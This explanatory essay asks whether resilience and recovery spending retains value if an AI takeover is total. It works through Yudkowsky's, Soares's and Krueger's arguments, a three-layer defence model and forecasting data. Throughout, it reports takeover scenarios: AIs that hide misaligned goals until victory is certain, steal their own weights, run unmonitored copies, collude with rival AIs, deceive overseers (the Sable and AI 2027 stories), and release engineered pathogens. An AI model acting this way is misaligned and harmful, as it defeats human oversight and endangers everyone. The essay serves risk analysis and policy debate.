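# Whether resilience and recovery investments keep their value if AI failure is total

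## The argument that resilience is worthless against a decisive takeover

In debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), a resilience investment is spending in advance that makes society harder to disable or quicker to recover. Most of these investments are ordinary, such as a hospital's backup generator, security patches for the software that runs a water company's pumps, or school air filters that remove viruses. Governments also keep food stocks, dig shelters and write continuity plans, which settle who gives orders if contact with the capital is lost. Patches and air filters are forms of hardening, which makes a system harder to break into, infect or switch off. Generators and food stocks are forms of redundancy, meaning spare systems or supplies that take over when the main ones fail. A shelter can also serve as a last layer, which keeps some people alive and able to rebuild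 once a catastrophe is global.

Some proposals are specific to AI. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system*, wants the country to deploy AI systems that actively fight malicious ones, because export controls and ethical pledges offer only limited protection. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an introductory essay from a newsletter on the subject, sorts measures by when they act. For example, if an AI system writes and sends convincing scam emails largely by itself, laws and better detection deter some scammers (avoidance), spam filters stop some of the remaining scams from stealing passwords (defence), and insurance pays back some of the money when a theft succeeds (remedy). The essay compares this to flood defences, which countries build even while they try to cut emissions.

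Insurance only works if somebody is left to pay and somebody to collect, and the argument against resilience starts from the fear that this may not be true after an AI failure. A partial failure is serious harm from AI after which people still hold power and can rebuild. A total failure is human extinction, or a loss of control to AI that people can never reverse. Either may follow a takeover attempt, which is an effort by an AI system to gain lasting control against human wishes, whether or not it succeeds. The system that worries people most is a misaligned superintelligence, which far outperforms every human at almost every mental task and has goals that conflict with human ones. Such a system might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others, and a takeover from that position is called a decisive takeover.

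### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A misaligned superintelligence strikes only when it expects to win.
2. By then it has foreseen the defences that people have built, or it has found a route that nobody planned for.
3. Its victory leaves nobody able to recover.
4. Therefore the money that people spent on resilience is wasted.

The premise about waiting rests on incentives. People who catch a system in a failed attempt can retrain or delete it, while the system loses little by looking harmless for another month. "Expects" need not imply any feeling here, since a chess engine also holds off on an attack that its search scores as losing.

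A system trained on much of the Internet will have learned about the well-known defences, and it can use a published continuity plan as a list of things to disable. If people have guarded all the obvious routes of attack, a much better planner can look for another that those defences don't cover.

The premise about recovery covers both extinction and a world whose survivors can never regain control. Grain and generators might well feed those survivors, but they would not return control to them.

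### Krueger, Yudkowsky and Soares

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal's Mila lab and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, comes close to saying outright that resilience is worthless against a decisive takeover. A 2026 research study on "human resilience infrastructure" includes more than 200 answers to questions about what capacities and practices would make people and their institutions resilient to AI. In his January answer, Krueger (2026) objected that the questions took the continued existence of humans for granted. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless somebody changes course. He thinks extinction could be more likely than not, and that it could come fast, through a rogue AI (an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and resists being stopped), or slowly, through what he and his co-workers call gradual disempowerment.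 He concludes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and calls for an international ban on the development of more powerful AI systems.

In that sentence, Krueger claims only that if everybody is dead, the food stocks did not help, which hardly anyone would dispute. Two sentences later he grants that other mitigations may reduce the risk, though not to an acceptable level. So he holds that a ban comes first and that nothing else is enough, not that a generator or a patch does nothing. That claim about priorities could be true even if every resilience measure helped a little.

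For the fast route, Krueger refers readers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supports the premises. Its chapter on a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence is titled "We'd Lose". In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) quotes the book's comparison of humanity's position to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military." According to Kraus, the book argues that a superintelligence could find strategies in areas of science that humans do not yet understand. It could also copy itself in minutes and, because chips switch far faster than neurons fire, could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. The book then spends three chapters on a fictional AI called Sable, which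 steals its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), runs a copy that nobody monitors, gains access to biology labs and starts a pandemic. Sable later improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic self-replicating factories.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject several proposed defenses against an AI takeover. In their book's online supplement, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* answers "No" and compares improving human brains to building a cyborg horse with the technology of 1908 and racing it against the Model T. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* also answers "No." It argues that current techniques do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend, and that fixing this would take a lot of trial and error, for which there is no room. According to The Spectator's review, the book argues that shutting the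 system down would fail too, because it could already have copied itself everywhere. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that friendly AIs would protect people, because humanity would not know how to steer those systems well enough to keep them on its side, and the AIs might collude with one another instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares are just as firm that humanity would get no second chance against a rogue superintelligence. In *Will there be warning shots?*, also from the supplement, they respond to people who hope for a "warning shot", a frightening but survivable incident after which governments act. They write that "once a rogue superintelligence exists as an opponent, humanity has essentially already lost." In their view, an AI that can kill everyone would not blunder and leave time for a last-second shutdown, and disasters that people survive will almost necessarily come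 from much dumber systems. They sound less certain in *Resources for Chapter 6*, the supplement to "We'd Lose" itself, which describes countering or containing a superintelligence as "a dicey affair". That phrase is milder than the chapter's title, though it may be ironic.

Yudkowsky has also made a different complaint, that people fail to build defences, in a comment under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong of a well-known takeover scenario. Some people expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI as long as progress is smooth. He asks them where the AI is that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built it beforehand. He adds that even Covid-19 did not get the riskiest virus research shut down, let alone bring about large investment in defences. This may well be right as a forecast, but it does not show that defences would fail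 if people built them, so someone who wants to fund air filters can agree with it.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky set out most of this argument in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with at least human-level ability in every area). All three premises appear in a later, revised version that MIRI hosts.

Yudkowsky writes that an AI with goals unlike ours would show no sign of them until it was nearly certain that its first open strike would bring victory. It would compare attacking now with waiting another month, and attack once it had too little to gain from waiting.

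He argues that people cannot foresee the route a smarter system would take, because it searches options that they do not. He compares this to showing the plans of an air conditioner to somebody from the thirteenth century, who would not see why the air comes out cold because the machine relies on physical laws they do not know. In his example, the AI gets onto the Internet and emails DNA sequences to firms that send back proteins. It then bribes or persuades someone who has no idea who the client is to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines that replicate using sunlight and air. These spread around the world on the wind, enter human bloodstreams and strike on a timer, killing everybody within the same second.

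Yudkowsky offers this example as a lower bound, since he thinks the AI's real plan would be at least as deadly. For resilience, that matters more than whether the chemistry would work. Screening DNA orders would block the example but would not refute the general claim. The example also needs human industry only at the beginning, so backup power and food stocks would not stop it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why recovery would be impossible with the idea of a "first critical try". Scientists normally fail, learn and try again, but if a misaligned AI at a dangerous level of intelligence kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from the error. People must therefore get alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that are safe for people, right the first time they run such a system. To show how low his bar for success is, he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." Taken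 literally, though, this leaves no room for partial failure. If an AI tried to kill everyone and failed because the defences held, the survivors would count as evidence that alignment had worked.

Much then depends on what makes a level of intelligence "dangerous". One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system that can get onto the Internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks. The number of machines it can hack depends on how well their owners have patched them. In another example, a paid human has to put the ingredients together. So the threshold depends on the world as well as the AI, and hardening can raise it, at least for systems near it. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that a stronger system will come along and cross the higher threshold. In his essay, he writes that five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the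 leading one can.

### Two readings of "worthless"

If a takeover has already succeeded, resilience was worthless almost by definition, because total failure means that nobody recovers. The only exceptions are side benefits, such as the flu cases that filtered air prevented in the years before. On this reading Krueger's sentence is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to divide a budget.

A government deciding whether to buy air filters does not know that a takeover has succeeded. At most, it knows that a capable system may attempt one. The value of the filters when the government decides therefore depends on their conversion chance, the probability that an investment turns an attempt that would have succeeded totally into a partial failure.

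*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* takes road safety as its historical case. Deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, and the essay attributes part of the decline to seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags. Yet seatbelts would look worthless to someone who studied only crashes in which a belted driver died, because that sample excludes every crash in which a belt saved the driver. Anyone who judges resilience only by takeovers that succeeded is selecting cases in the same way.

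People spend money on resilience before they know whether a takeover attempt will succeed. To conclude that the money is wasted, a critic has to show that defences have almost no chance of making an otherwise successful attempt fail, that they do not affect when an attempt comes, and that failed attempts are too rare or too mild to prepare for. The premises that an AI would wait until it could win, use routes nobody foresaw and win permanently are meant to show this. These premises are predictions about future AI systems and could be false, so nobody can establish them by defining "takeover" as an attempt that succeeds.

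How sure a person is of disaster also matters a lot. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once gave a newspaper columnist a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. That leaves half a percent for everything that might go right, including whatever defences people are likely to build, so for someone that certain the two readings are nearly the same. Most people in the field are much less certain. *Book Review*, a review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes them as uncertain and confused, putting the chance that AI turns on humanity catastrophically at perhaps 5, 15 or 30 percent, and looking for the least bad incremental solutions. On their estimates, most of the probability lies in futures without a successful takeover, and some of those futures include serious harm from which people could recover.

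None of this shows that a resilience investment has a large chance of changing the outcome of a decisive takeover. Multiplying a tiny chance by eight billion lives doesn't justify a purchase, because the same calculation would justify nearly anything. Anyone proposing an investment has to explain why it would change the outcome against an opponent that strong.

### Cost, time and attempts that fall short

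One such reason is that defences make a takeover harder, which challenges the premise that a superintelligence will get around whatever people have built. Kraus uses the book's own story to argue that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could have made each obstacle Sable overcomes more difficult. If AI companies guarded their weights better, Sable might struggle to steal them. Tighter security at biolabs would make the pandemic harder to start. Researchers might have caught Sable early if they had been alarmed when it began to think in a language they could not read, and cheap language models could review a stronger system's memories and messages for signs of malice.

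The obvious reply is that Sable would then have done something else. That reply is hard to answer if the AI outmatches us as a modern army outmatches cavalry. It is weaker if the AI is only somewhat better than people, and Kraus's doubts about self-replicating factories are specifically about "only moderately superhuman" systems. Defences can also work against routes nobody planned for. For example, air filters work against an airborne germ whether or not anybody predicted which germ it would be or who would release it. Such a measure can protect against many different plans that depend on the same step. It does nothing against a plan that avoids that step, and Yudkowsky's timer in the bloodstream suggests that such plans may exist.

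The argument from time starts from the same premise, that the AI waits until it expects to win, but leads to the opposite conclusion, that resilience has value. If a system waits until victory is nearly certain, anything that makes victory less certain should make it wait longer. Inventing a route to takeover that nobody foresaw also takes time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to go fast, because a superintelligence would simulate much of the work, learn more from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that the speed-ups could be very large but thinks it is unclear how quickly novel weapons would follow.

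The hidden system may also be growing stronger during the extra months, and in "AGI Ruin" Yudkowsky insists that delay does not lift the deadline unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops completely everywhere. So delay has value if people use it. They might improve alignment research with the help of weaker AIs, which is one of Kraus's hopes, or negotiate the kind of ban that Krueger asks for and that Yudkowsky and Soares also want, with monitoring of most high-performance AI chips worldwide. The two camps therefore need each other more than the word "meaningless" suggests, because a treaty takes time to negotiate and hardening may supply some of that time.

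Some critics reject the premise that a misaligned system would wait for a good chance of success. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such systems may well take long shots. One reason, which it attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord, is that a model due for replacement within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance at all, because its successor may have other goals. If that is right, the first attempts could come from systems roughly as powerful as humanity or weaker, against which patches, spare capacity and rehearsed plans are most likely to work.

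Yudkowsky and Soares allow that lesser AIs could do great harm, and one of their own examples is a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon that decimates the population. They doubt that people would draw the right lesson from such a disaster, or that it would teach them much about superintelligence, since an AI a tenth of the way there does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Kraus replies that they give no clear reason to expect such a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to take over. Whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones is an empirical question.

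Even if partial and total AI failures are sharply distinct, a partial failure can make a total one more likely. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a post on LessWrong, describes how a severe pandemic could burden society so heavily that governments have no attention left for AI, while companies go on developing it at nearly the old pace. The chance to regulate would then pass. Filters, stockpiles and continuity plans that keep governments working through a pandemic would therefore help reduce the risk from superintelligence, without having to stop one directly.

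Yudkowsky and Soares describe how defensive work could make things worse. They suggest that after an AI-assisted attack, AI companies might say that the real danger was always bad people and that they must rush to build a better AI for pandemic defence. Money for resilience would then protect people from the next terrorist but also bring superintelligence nearer. That risk is much smaller for grain stores and air filters, which don't require more powerful AI, than for the kind of AI "immune system" that Nouri proposes.

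## A model of three layers of defence, with numbers

Whether an investment would change the outcome of a takeover attempt depends on several probabilities, and it helps to keep them separate. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg offer a simple way to do this in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They argue that most disasters, even terrible ones, have practically no chance of killing everyone because a disaster would first have to get past three layers of defence.

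The first layer, prevention, keeps a catastrophe from happening. For instance, a company might scrap an unsafe AI system before anybody runs it. The second layer, response, keeps a catastrophe from becoming global, as when health authorities contain an outbreak. The third layer, resilience, keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. People live scattered across the planet and some have several years of food stored, so a few might survive and rebuild.

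Each layer has a probability of failing:

- c is the probability that a risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe.
- g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has happened.
- e is the probability that it ends in extinction, given that it has become global.

The probability p that the risk causes extinction within some period, say by 2100, is the product of the three:

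p = c × g × e

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "resilience" more narrowly than most people do, to mean only the last layer, such as shelters and isolated communities. They count work done in advance to limit damage as response, so air filters and backup generators mostly lower g. Software patches may even lower c, if they stop an attack completely. They admit that the boundaries are blurry, but the distinction matters for the argument about AI, because showing that shelters are hopeless would not show that patches are.

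### Counting halvings

Suppose that c is 0.1, g is 0.5 and e is 0.99 (all three numbers are invented). Then p is 0.0495, or about 5 percent. If better prevention halves c to 0.05, p also halves, to 0.02475. If a shelter programme lowers e from 0.99 to 0.98, p falls to 0.049, only about 1 percent lower, even though the shelters double humanity's chance of surviving a global catastrophe from 1 percent to 2 percent.

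Because the factors multiply, the same relative change in any of them has the same effect on p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how many times people could halve each factor with the money they have. Percentage points are a poor guide because cutting c by 0.1 lowers p by 0.1 × g × e, which is a lot if the other two layers are weak and very little if they are strong.

They warn that factors close to 100 percent may be much harder to halve than small ones. In the example, halving e would mean raising the chance of survival from 1 percent to just over 50 percent. Their own illustration is a large asteroid. If one hits the Earth, the damage is almost certain to be global, so g is close to 1. There may be little anyone can do to lower g, so they advise spending on deflecting asteroids and securing food production instead.

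The argument that resilience is worthless has the same form, with a superintelligence in place of the asteroid and e in place of g. In the model's terms, the claim is that e is near 1 and that nobody can change it. The second part matters more, because a factor of 0.99 would be a good target if some cheap measure could lower it to 0.5, while a factor of 0.3 would be a poor target if nothing affected it. If the claim is meant to cover filters, generators and patches as well as shelters, then g must also be impossible to change.

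There is some reason to think that e would be high for a hostile AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort extinction risks by how they reach the last survivors. A virus that travels with people may never arrive on a remote island, while a poison in the atmosphere reaches everyone. They class a hostile AI as an agency risk, in which an actor deliberately tries to reach every survivor, and give the example of an agent that kills people so that they cannot interfere with its goals. Unlike an asteroid, such an actor can anticipate survival plans and respond to them.

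The same AI example looks less hopeless at the response layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect such a disaster to become global through leverage, meaning a few very large jumps in scale, though they say it might instead spread through many smaller steps. Leverage leaves few chances to intervene, but blocking even one jump would help a great deal. If an AI needs a particular laboratory or data centre to become dangerous everywhere, guarding that place may lower g considerably. For risks that spread step by step, they recommend early detection, a short delay before the response, and plans that the disaster itself cannot disable. They suggest, for example, not keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. Keeping plans offline matters even more when the attacker is an AI that can read the computer's files.

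They usually favour spending on all three layers, because each gets harder to improve as the cheap measures run out. Suppose the first billion dollars for prevention halves c, the second cuts it by a quarter, and the tenth by only 1 percent. At that point, spending a billion to cut e from 0.99 to 0.98 is just as good. But the advice only holds if the budget is large and each layer has a decent chance of stopping the risk. With these numbers and only one billion to spend, all of it should go to prevention.

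Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave out interactions between the layers. An asteroid's chance of arriving does not depend on how much grain people have stored. But if better defences delay a takeover attempt, investing in the later layers also lowers c, at least for a while, so the simple product understates the value of that investment.

### The conversion chance in a worked example

The model covers only extinction, so p excludes the case where an AI lets a few million people live but never gives back control, although that counts as a total failure. It also excludes the harm from catastrophes that people survive. A calculation for a single takeover attempt can include both.

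Suppose 80 percent of attempts would cause a total failure and the other 20 percent a partial failure. If a partial failure counts as 1 unit of harm and a total failure as 1,000, the expected harm from an attempt is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1 = 800.2 units.

Now suppose that a package of resilience investments makes partial failures 30 percent milder. It also has a conversion chance of 1 percent, so it turns one in a hundred would-be total failures into a partial one. The package saves harm in two ways:

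- Milder partial failures save 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 units per attempt.
- Conversions happen in 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 of all attempts. Each replaces 1,000 units of harm with 0.7 (a partial failure that is already 30 percent milder), so together they save 0.008 × 999.3 = 7.99 units.

That makes about 8.05 units per attempt. A prevention programme that stopped 1 percent of attempts from happening would save 1 percent of 800.2, or about 8.00 units. The two are almost equal, even though four in five attempts would have succeeded totally.

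However, more than 99 percent of resilience's benefit comes from the conversions. If the conversion chance is zero, resilience saves 0.06 units instead of 8.05, while prevention still saves 8.00, over 130 times as much. In that case, Krueger's view that everything except a ban is secondary makes sense. The disagreement is about whether the conversion chance is closer to 1 percent or to zero, and about how much worse a total failure is than a partial one.

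| Harm of a total failure, in partial failures | Resilience, conversion chance 1% | Resilience, conversion chance 0.1% | Resilience, conversion chance 0 | Preventing 1% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.05 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 8.00 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

A weight of 10 is right if a partial failure kills a tenth of humanity and only people alive today count, because extinction is then ten times as bad. At that weight, resilience saves three quarters as much as prevention even with no conversions, and below a weight of about 7 it saves more. People who also count future generations will choose a far higher weight, as will people who expect a typical partial failure to kill thousands rather than hundreds of millions.

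At high weights, resilience is worth about as much as prevention when its conversion chance equals the share of attempts that prevention stops. This assumes the two programmes cost the same, and nobody knows whether a billion dollars buys 1 percent on either measure.

The example also leaves out that a partial failure can make a later total one more likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the deadliest accident in aviation history as an example of one disaster leading to another. Two planes collided on the runway of an airport that was congested because of a terrorist attack on another airport. Suppose that a partial AI failure raises the chance of a later total failure by one percentage point. With total failure weighted at 1,000, that adds 10 units to the harm of every partial failure. If resilience also removes 30 percent of this extra harm, it saves 0.66 units per attempt even when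 its conversion chance is zero. That is eleven times the earlier figure, but still about a twelfth of what prevention saves.

### What forecasters expect

Real estimates exist for some of these inputs, but not for the conversion chance. The best-known set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts on various risks. They explained their forecasts in writing, debated them in teams and could revise them.

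Tournament participants made separate forecasts for AI catastrophe, in which more than 10 percent of humans die within five years, and AI extinction, which leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median forecasts. The last column below shows the ratio of the two medians.

| Group | By | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
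|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

In the three-layer model, the probability of a global catastrophe is c × g, so the last column is a rough estimate of e, and it is far below 1. Even the AI experts, who were much more worried than the superforecasters, thought a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity would probably leave survivors. In both groups the ratio is higher for later dates, perhaps because forecasters expected the AI systems of 2100 to be far more capable than those of 2030.

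This doesn't refute the people who fear a decisive takeover. The forecasts cover all kinds of AI catastrophe, possibly including wars and engineered plagues that people start with the help of AI, and an average can hide a very high e for one kind. If a fifth of the catastrophes were decisive takeovers with e at 0.99, and e were about 0.06 for the rest, the overall figure would still be about 25 percent. The tournament also counted deaths rather than loss of control. A world with a billion powerless survivors would count as a catastrophe that humanity survived, so the chance of total failure should be higher than the chance of extinction. Dividing medians is also crude, since the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

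Suppose that 25 percent of attempts would succeed totally, instead of the 80 percent in the worked example. With a weight of 1,000 and a conversion chance of 1 percent, resilience would save 2.72 units per attempt and prevention 2.51. With a conversion chance of zero, resilience would save about 0.23. Prevention would then save about eleven times as much as resilience, compared with over 130 times as much at 80 percent, so the comparison depends a good deal on how many attempts fall short of total success.

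The forecasts are now old, and some have proved inaccurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analysed 38 questions whose answers are now known and found that both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts gave probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent to the scores that language models actually reached on three tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and the superforecasters gave 9, 7 and 20 percent. People who underestimate how fast AI improves may also underestimate how strong an attacking AI would be. Hadshar reports that, after the tournament, participants who were told to assume human-level AI by 2070 gave higher risks of extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent.

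Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer numbers, from a survey in May and June 2026. It describes a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10 percent of people at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 in the slow scenario, and at 5 and 10 percent in the rapid one. The published summary has no forecast for extinction, so these numbers cannot be used to update the estimate of e.

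The same survey suggests that smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gives a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70 percent. They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the causes. Most such events would not be takeover attempts, but hardened water systems and backup power would be useful in many of them, so the case for buying them does not depend only on the risk of a takeover.

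All the very small probabilities deserve suspicion. Comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discuss a survey in which members of the public estimated extinction risk as about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") than in percentages. One of the institute's employees replied that he would expect a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who are more used to such questions. But a conversion chance is a less familiar quantity than any of these, and nobody has a record of estimating it well. The 1 percent in the worked example could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

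### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

Few people have tried to compare what a dollar buys in the last layer with what it buys in AI safety. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) attempts this comparison for "resilient foods", which people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, sugar from plant fibre, protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, and seaweed. These foods are meant for nuclear winters and large crop failures, not for stopping a rogue AI.

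The comparison uses two versions of a model that draws thousands of random values for each uncertain input. One version relies partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, the other on the judgement of Anders Sandberg, who also worked on the three-layer model. For food, the chain of reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia has a chance of about 0.6 percent a year in the survey version and 0.5 percent in Sandberg's.
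2. It would destroy 42 percent of the value of humanity's long-term future according to the survey, or 7 percent according to Sandberg.
3. Spending roughly $100 million on research and planning for resilient foods would avert 30 percent of that loss, or 20 percent in Sandberg's version.

The model adds smaller food crises, in which about a tenth of the world's harvest fails. For AI, it starts from the loss that developing human-level AI might cause, between 5 and 6 percent of humanity's future. It assumes that doubling all AI safety work would avert another 3 percent of the bad outcomes. The field would by then have about 500 researchers, each costing $6 million over a career, or $3 billion in total.

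In the survey version, each of the first dollars spent on resilient foods did 400 times as much good as a further dollar spent on AI safety, and the hundred-millionth dollar did 6 times as much. Denkenberger and colleagues put the probability that resilient foods are the better buy at 98 percent for the first dollars and 84 percent for the hundred-millionth. In Sandberg's version, the probabilities were 99 and 93 percent. AI safety became the better buy only when Denkenberger and colleagues set three to five of the most important inputs to their pessimistic ends at the same time.

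Much of this follows from how little had been spent on resilient foods, an estimated total of under $1 million. The model assumes that each further dollar does less good in proportion to the total already spent, so a field with almost no funding looks very attractive beside one with $3 billion. That assumption may be right, but the result shows that neglected work is cheap to start, not that the last layer matters more than prevention.

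The survey is weak evidence. Only 8 of 32 researchers replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four had ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which ran the survey and works on resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues say this probably biases the results towards food. They also write that humanity's long-run future is difficult to predict, which makes their overall confidence much lower than the percentages suggest.

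The result also depends on a low estimate of the danger from AI. Someone who thinks the expected loss is ten times as large, which would be close to Krueger's view, should also value AI safety ten times as much. The hundred-millionth dollar for food would then do less good than a dollar for AI safety, but the first dollars for food would still do about 40 times as much good in the survey version and 10 times as much in Sandberg's.

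Denkenberger and colleagues assume that resilient foods, as a last layer of defence, do nothing against a hostile AI, and they still recommend funding them. They expect the benefits to stop once human-level AI appears, because the AI either destroys humanity or provides much better ways to survive a failed harvest. A small conversion chance would add to the value they estimate, for example if stored food helped people get through a long shutdown of networks and power.

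An earlier paper, *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), covers a scenario closer to what an AI attack might do. It finds a 50 to 88 percent probability that spending about $40 million on plans for a world that has lost its electricity and industry would do more good per dollar than AI safety. This result is less one-sided than the one for food. The paper adds that AI safety is still more important overall and should get more money in total, which fits with the idea that small sums can do a lot of good in a neglected area.

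### Money for the earlier layers

The most direct objection to spending on resilience, such as shelters and filters, is that the same money would do more good in prevention, such as alignment research or monitoring AI chips. Preventing an attempt also spares people the disaster that a converted attempt would still cause, an advantage that p leaves out.

In the worked example, this objection holds whenever a dollar spent on prevention stops a larger share of attempts than a dollar spent on resilience would convert. The tournament's participants seem to have taken a similar view of AI in general. Hadshar reports that when they divided an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100. The participants did not say how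 much of the AI money should go to prevention rather than to surviving a failure.

Hadshar also notes that the size of a risk does not matter for spending if nothing can be done about it. That applies to prevention as well as to the last layer. Yudkowsky thinks that current alignment methods will fail, and if so, spending another million dollars on them may not lower c at all. Someone that pessimistic needs a separate reason to believe that spending on prevention works. Yudkowsky and Krueger think an international ban could work, but it isn't obvious that the money for air filters could help bring one about.

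Money for resilience and money for AI safety often come from different budgets. A hospital manager can buy a generator but cannot make an AI system safer. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that humanitarian aid, at about $30 billion a year, could pay for resilient foods, because smaller food crises alone would justify the cost and those crises would hit the poor hardest. They also want to employ people who already know the technology, such as biofuel experts who turn plant fibre into sugar. Few of these people would otherwise be doing alignment research.

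The objection is much stronger against purchases that are useful only against AI failure and compete with prevention for donors, computer scientists or political attention. A flu season is enough to justify buying many air filters, but the case for an expensive bunker against a superintelligence would have to rest almost entirely on its conversion chance.

### Complacency

Preparation could also make people careless. If governments believe society would survive an AI disaster, they may allow riskier systems, and AI companies may find it easier to argue for faster development. Economists call this moral hazard, as when a driver takes more risks because he is insured.

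Denkenberger and colleagues tried to measure how much complacency offsets the benefit of resilient foods by asking how much the fear of nuclear winter had restrained the superpowers. Mikhail Gorbachev said studies of nuclear winter were one reason he reduced the Soviet arsenal. In the last years of the Cold War, arsenals shrank by about 20 percent, which they estimate would have cut the damage from a nuclear war by about 10 percent. The expected death toll had risen roughly tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions, which they count as an increase of about 1,000 percent. Dividing 10 by 1,000 gives 0.01, so a 1 percent change in how bad people expect a war to be changes the actual damage by 0.01 percent. On this estimate, complacency cancels about 1 percent of the benefit of resilient foods. Their two models use averages of 4 and 0.4 percent.

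The nuclear case is a single historical episode with many other causes, including the Soviet Union's lack of money, and AI companies may respond to danger quite differently from superpowers. In the worked example with a 1 percent conversion chance, resilience lowers the expected harm from an attempt by about 1 percent. If people reacted as weakly as in the nuclear case, complacency would raise the number of attempts by 0.01 percent. This would add about 0.08 units of harm, compared with a benefit of 8.05 units.

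If a 1 percent drop in expected harm brought 1 percent more attempts, the benefit would be gone. An even weaker reaction would cancel it if people overrated their protection. Suppose the conversion chance is zero, but the public believes that food stocks and bunkers have made an AI takeover 10 percent less harmful. Even a reaction as weak as the nuclear one would then produce 0.1 percent more attempts and about 0.8 units of extra harm, over ten times the 0.06 units that the preparations save.

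The danger comes mainly from people believing they have protection that they don't, so what sellers and politicians claim for a measure matters as much as the measure itself. A city that installs air filters against flu and wildfire smoke gives nobody a reason to relax about superintelligence, but people might relax if a government announced a national AI survival programme, especially if it cited the programme when approving the next, more powerful system.

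## Defences against the engineered plague in AI 2027

A detailed story of an AI takeover at least shows where an air filter might get in the way, though nobody can measure the filter's conversion chance against a superintelligence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known such story, a month-by-month forecast with two endings. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to reach human-level ability in every area, though they added a note afterwards that their median estimates were somewhat later.

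### The "race" ending

In the darker ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, so an oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 gives excellent advice and wins the trust of the American government and military. It also secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which is misaligned too. In 2029 the two design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which people welcome as the guarantor of a peace treaty.

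In AI 2027, an AI called Consensus-1 runs a robot economy that eventually needs the land where people live. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen pathogens in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed to almost everyone and then triggers them. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

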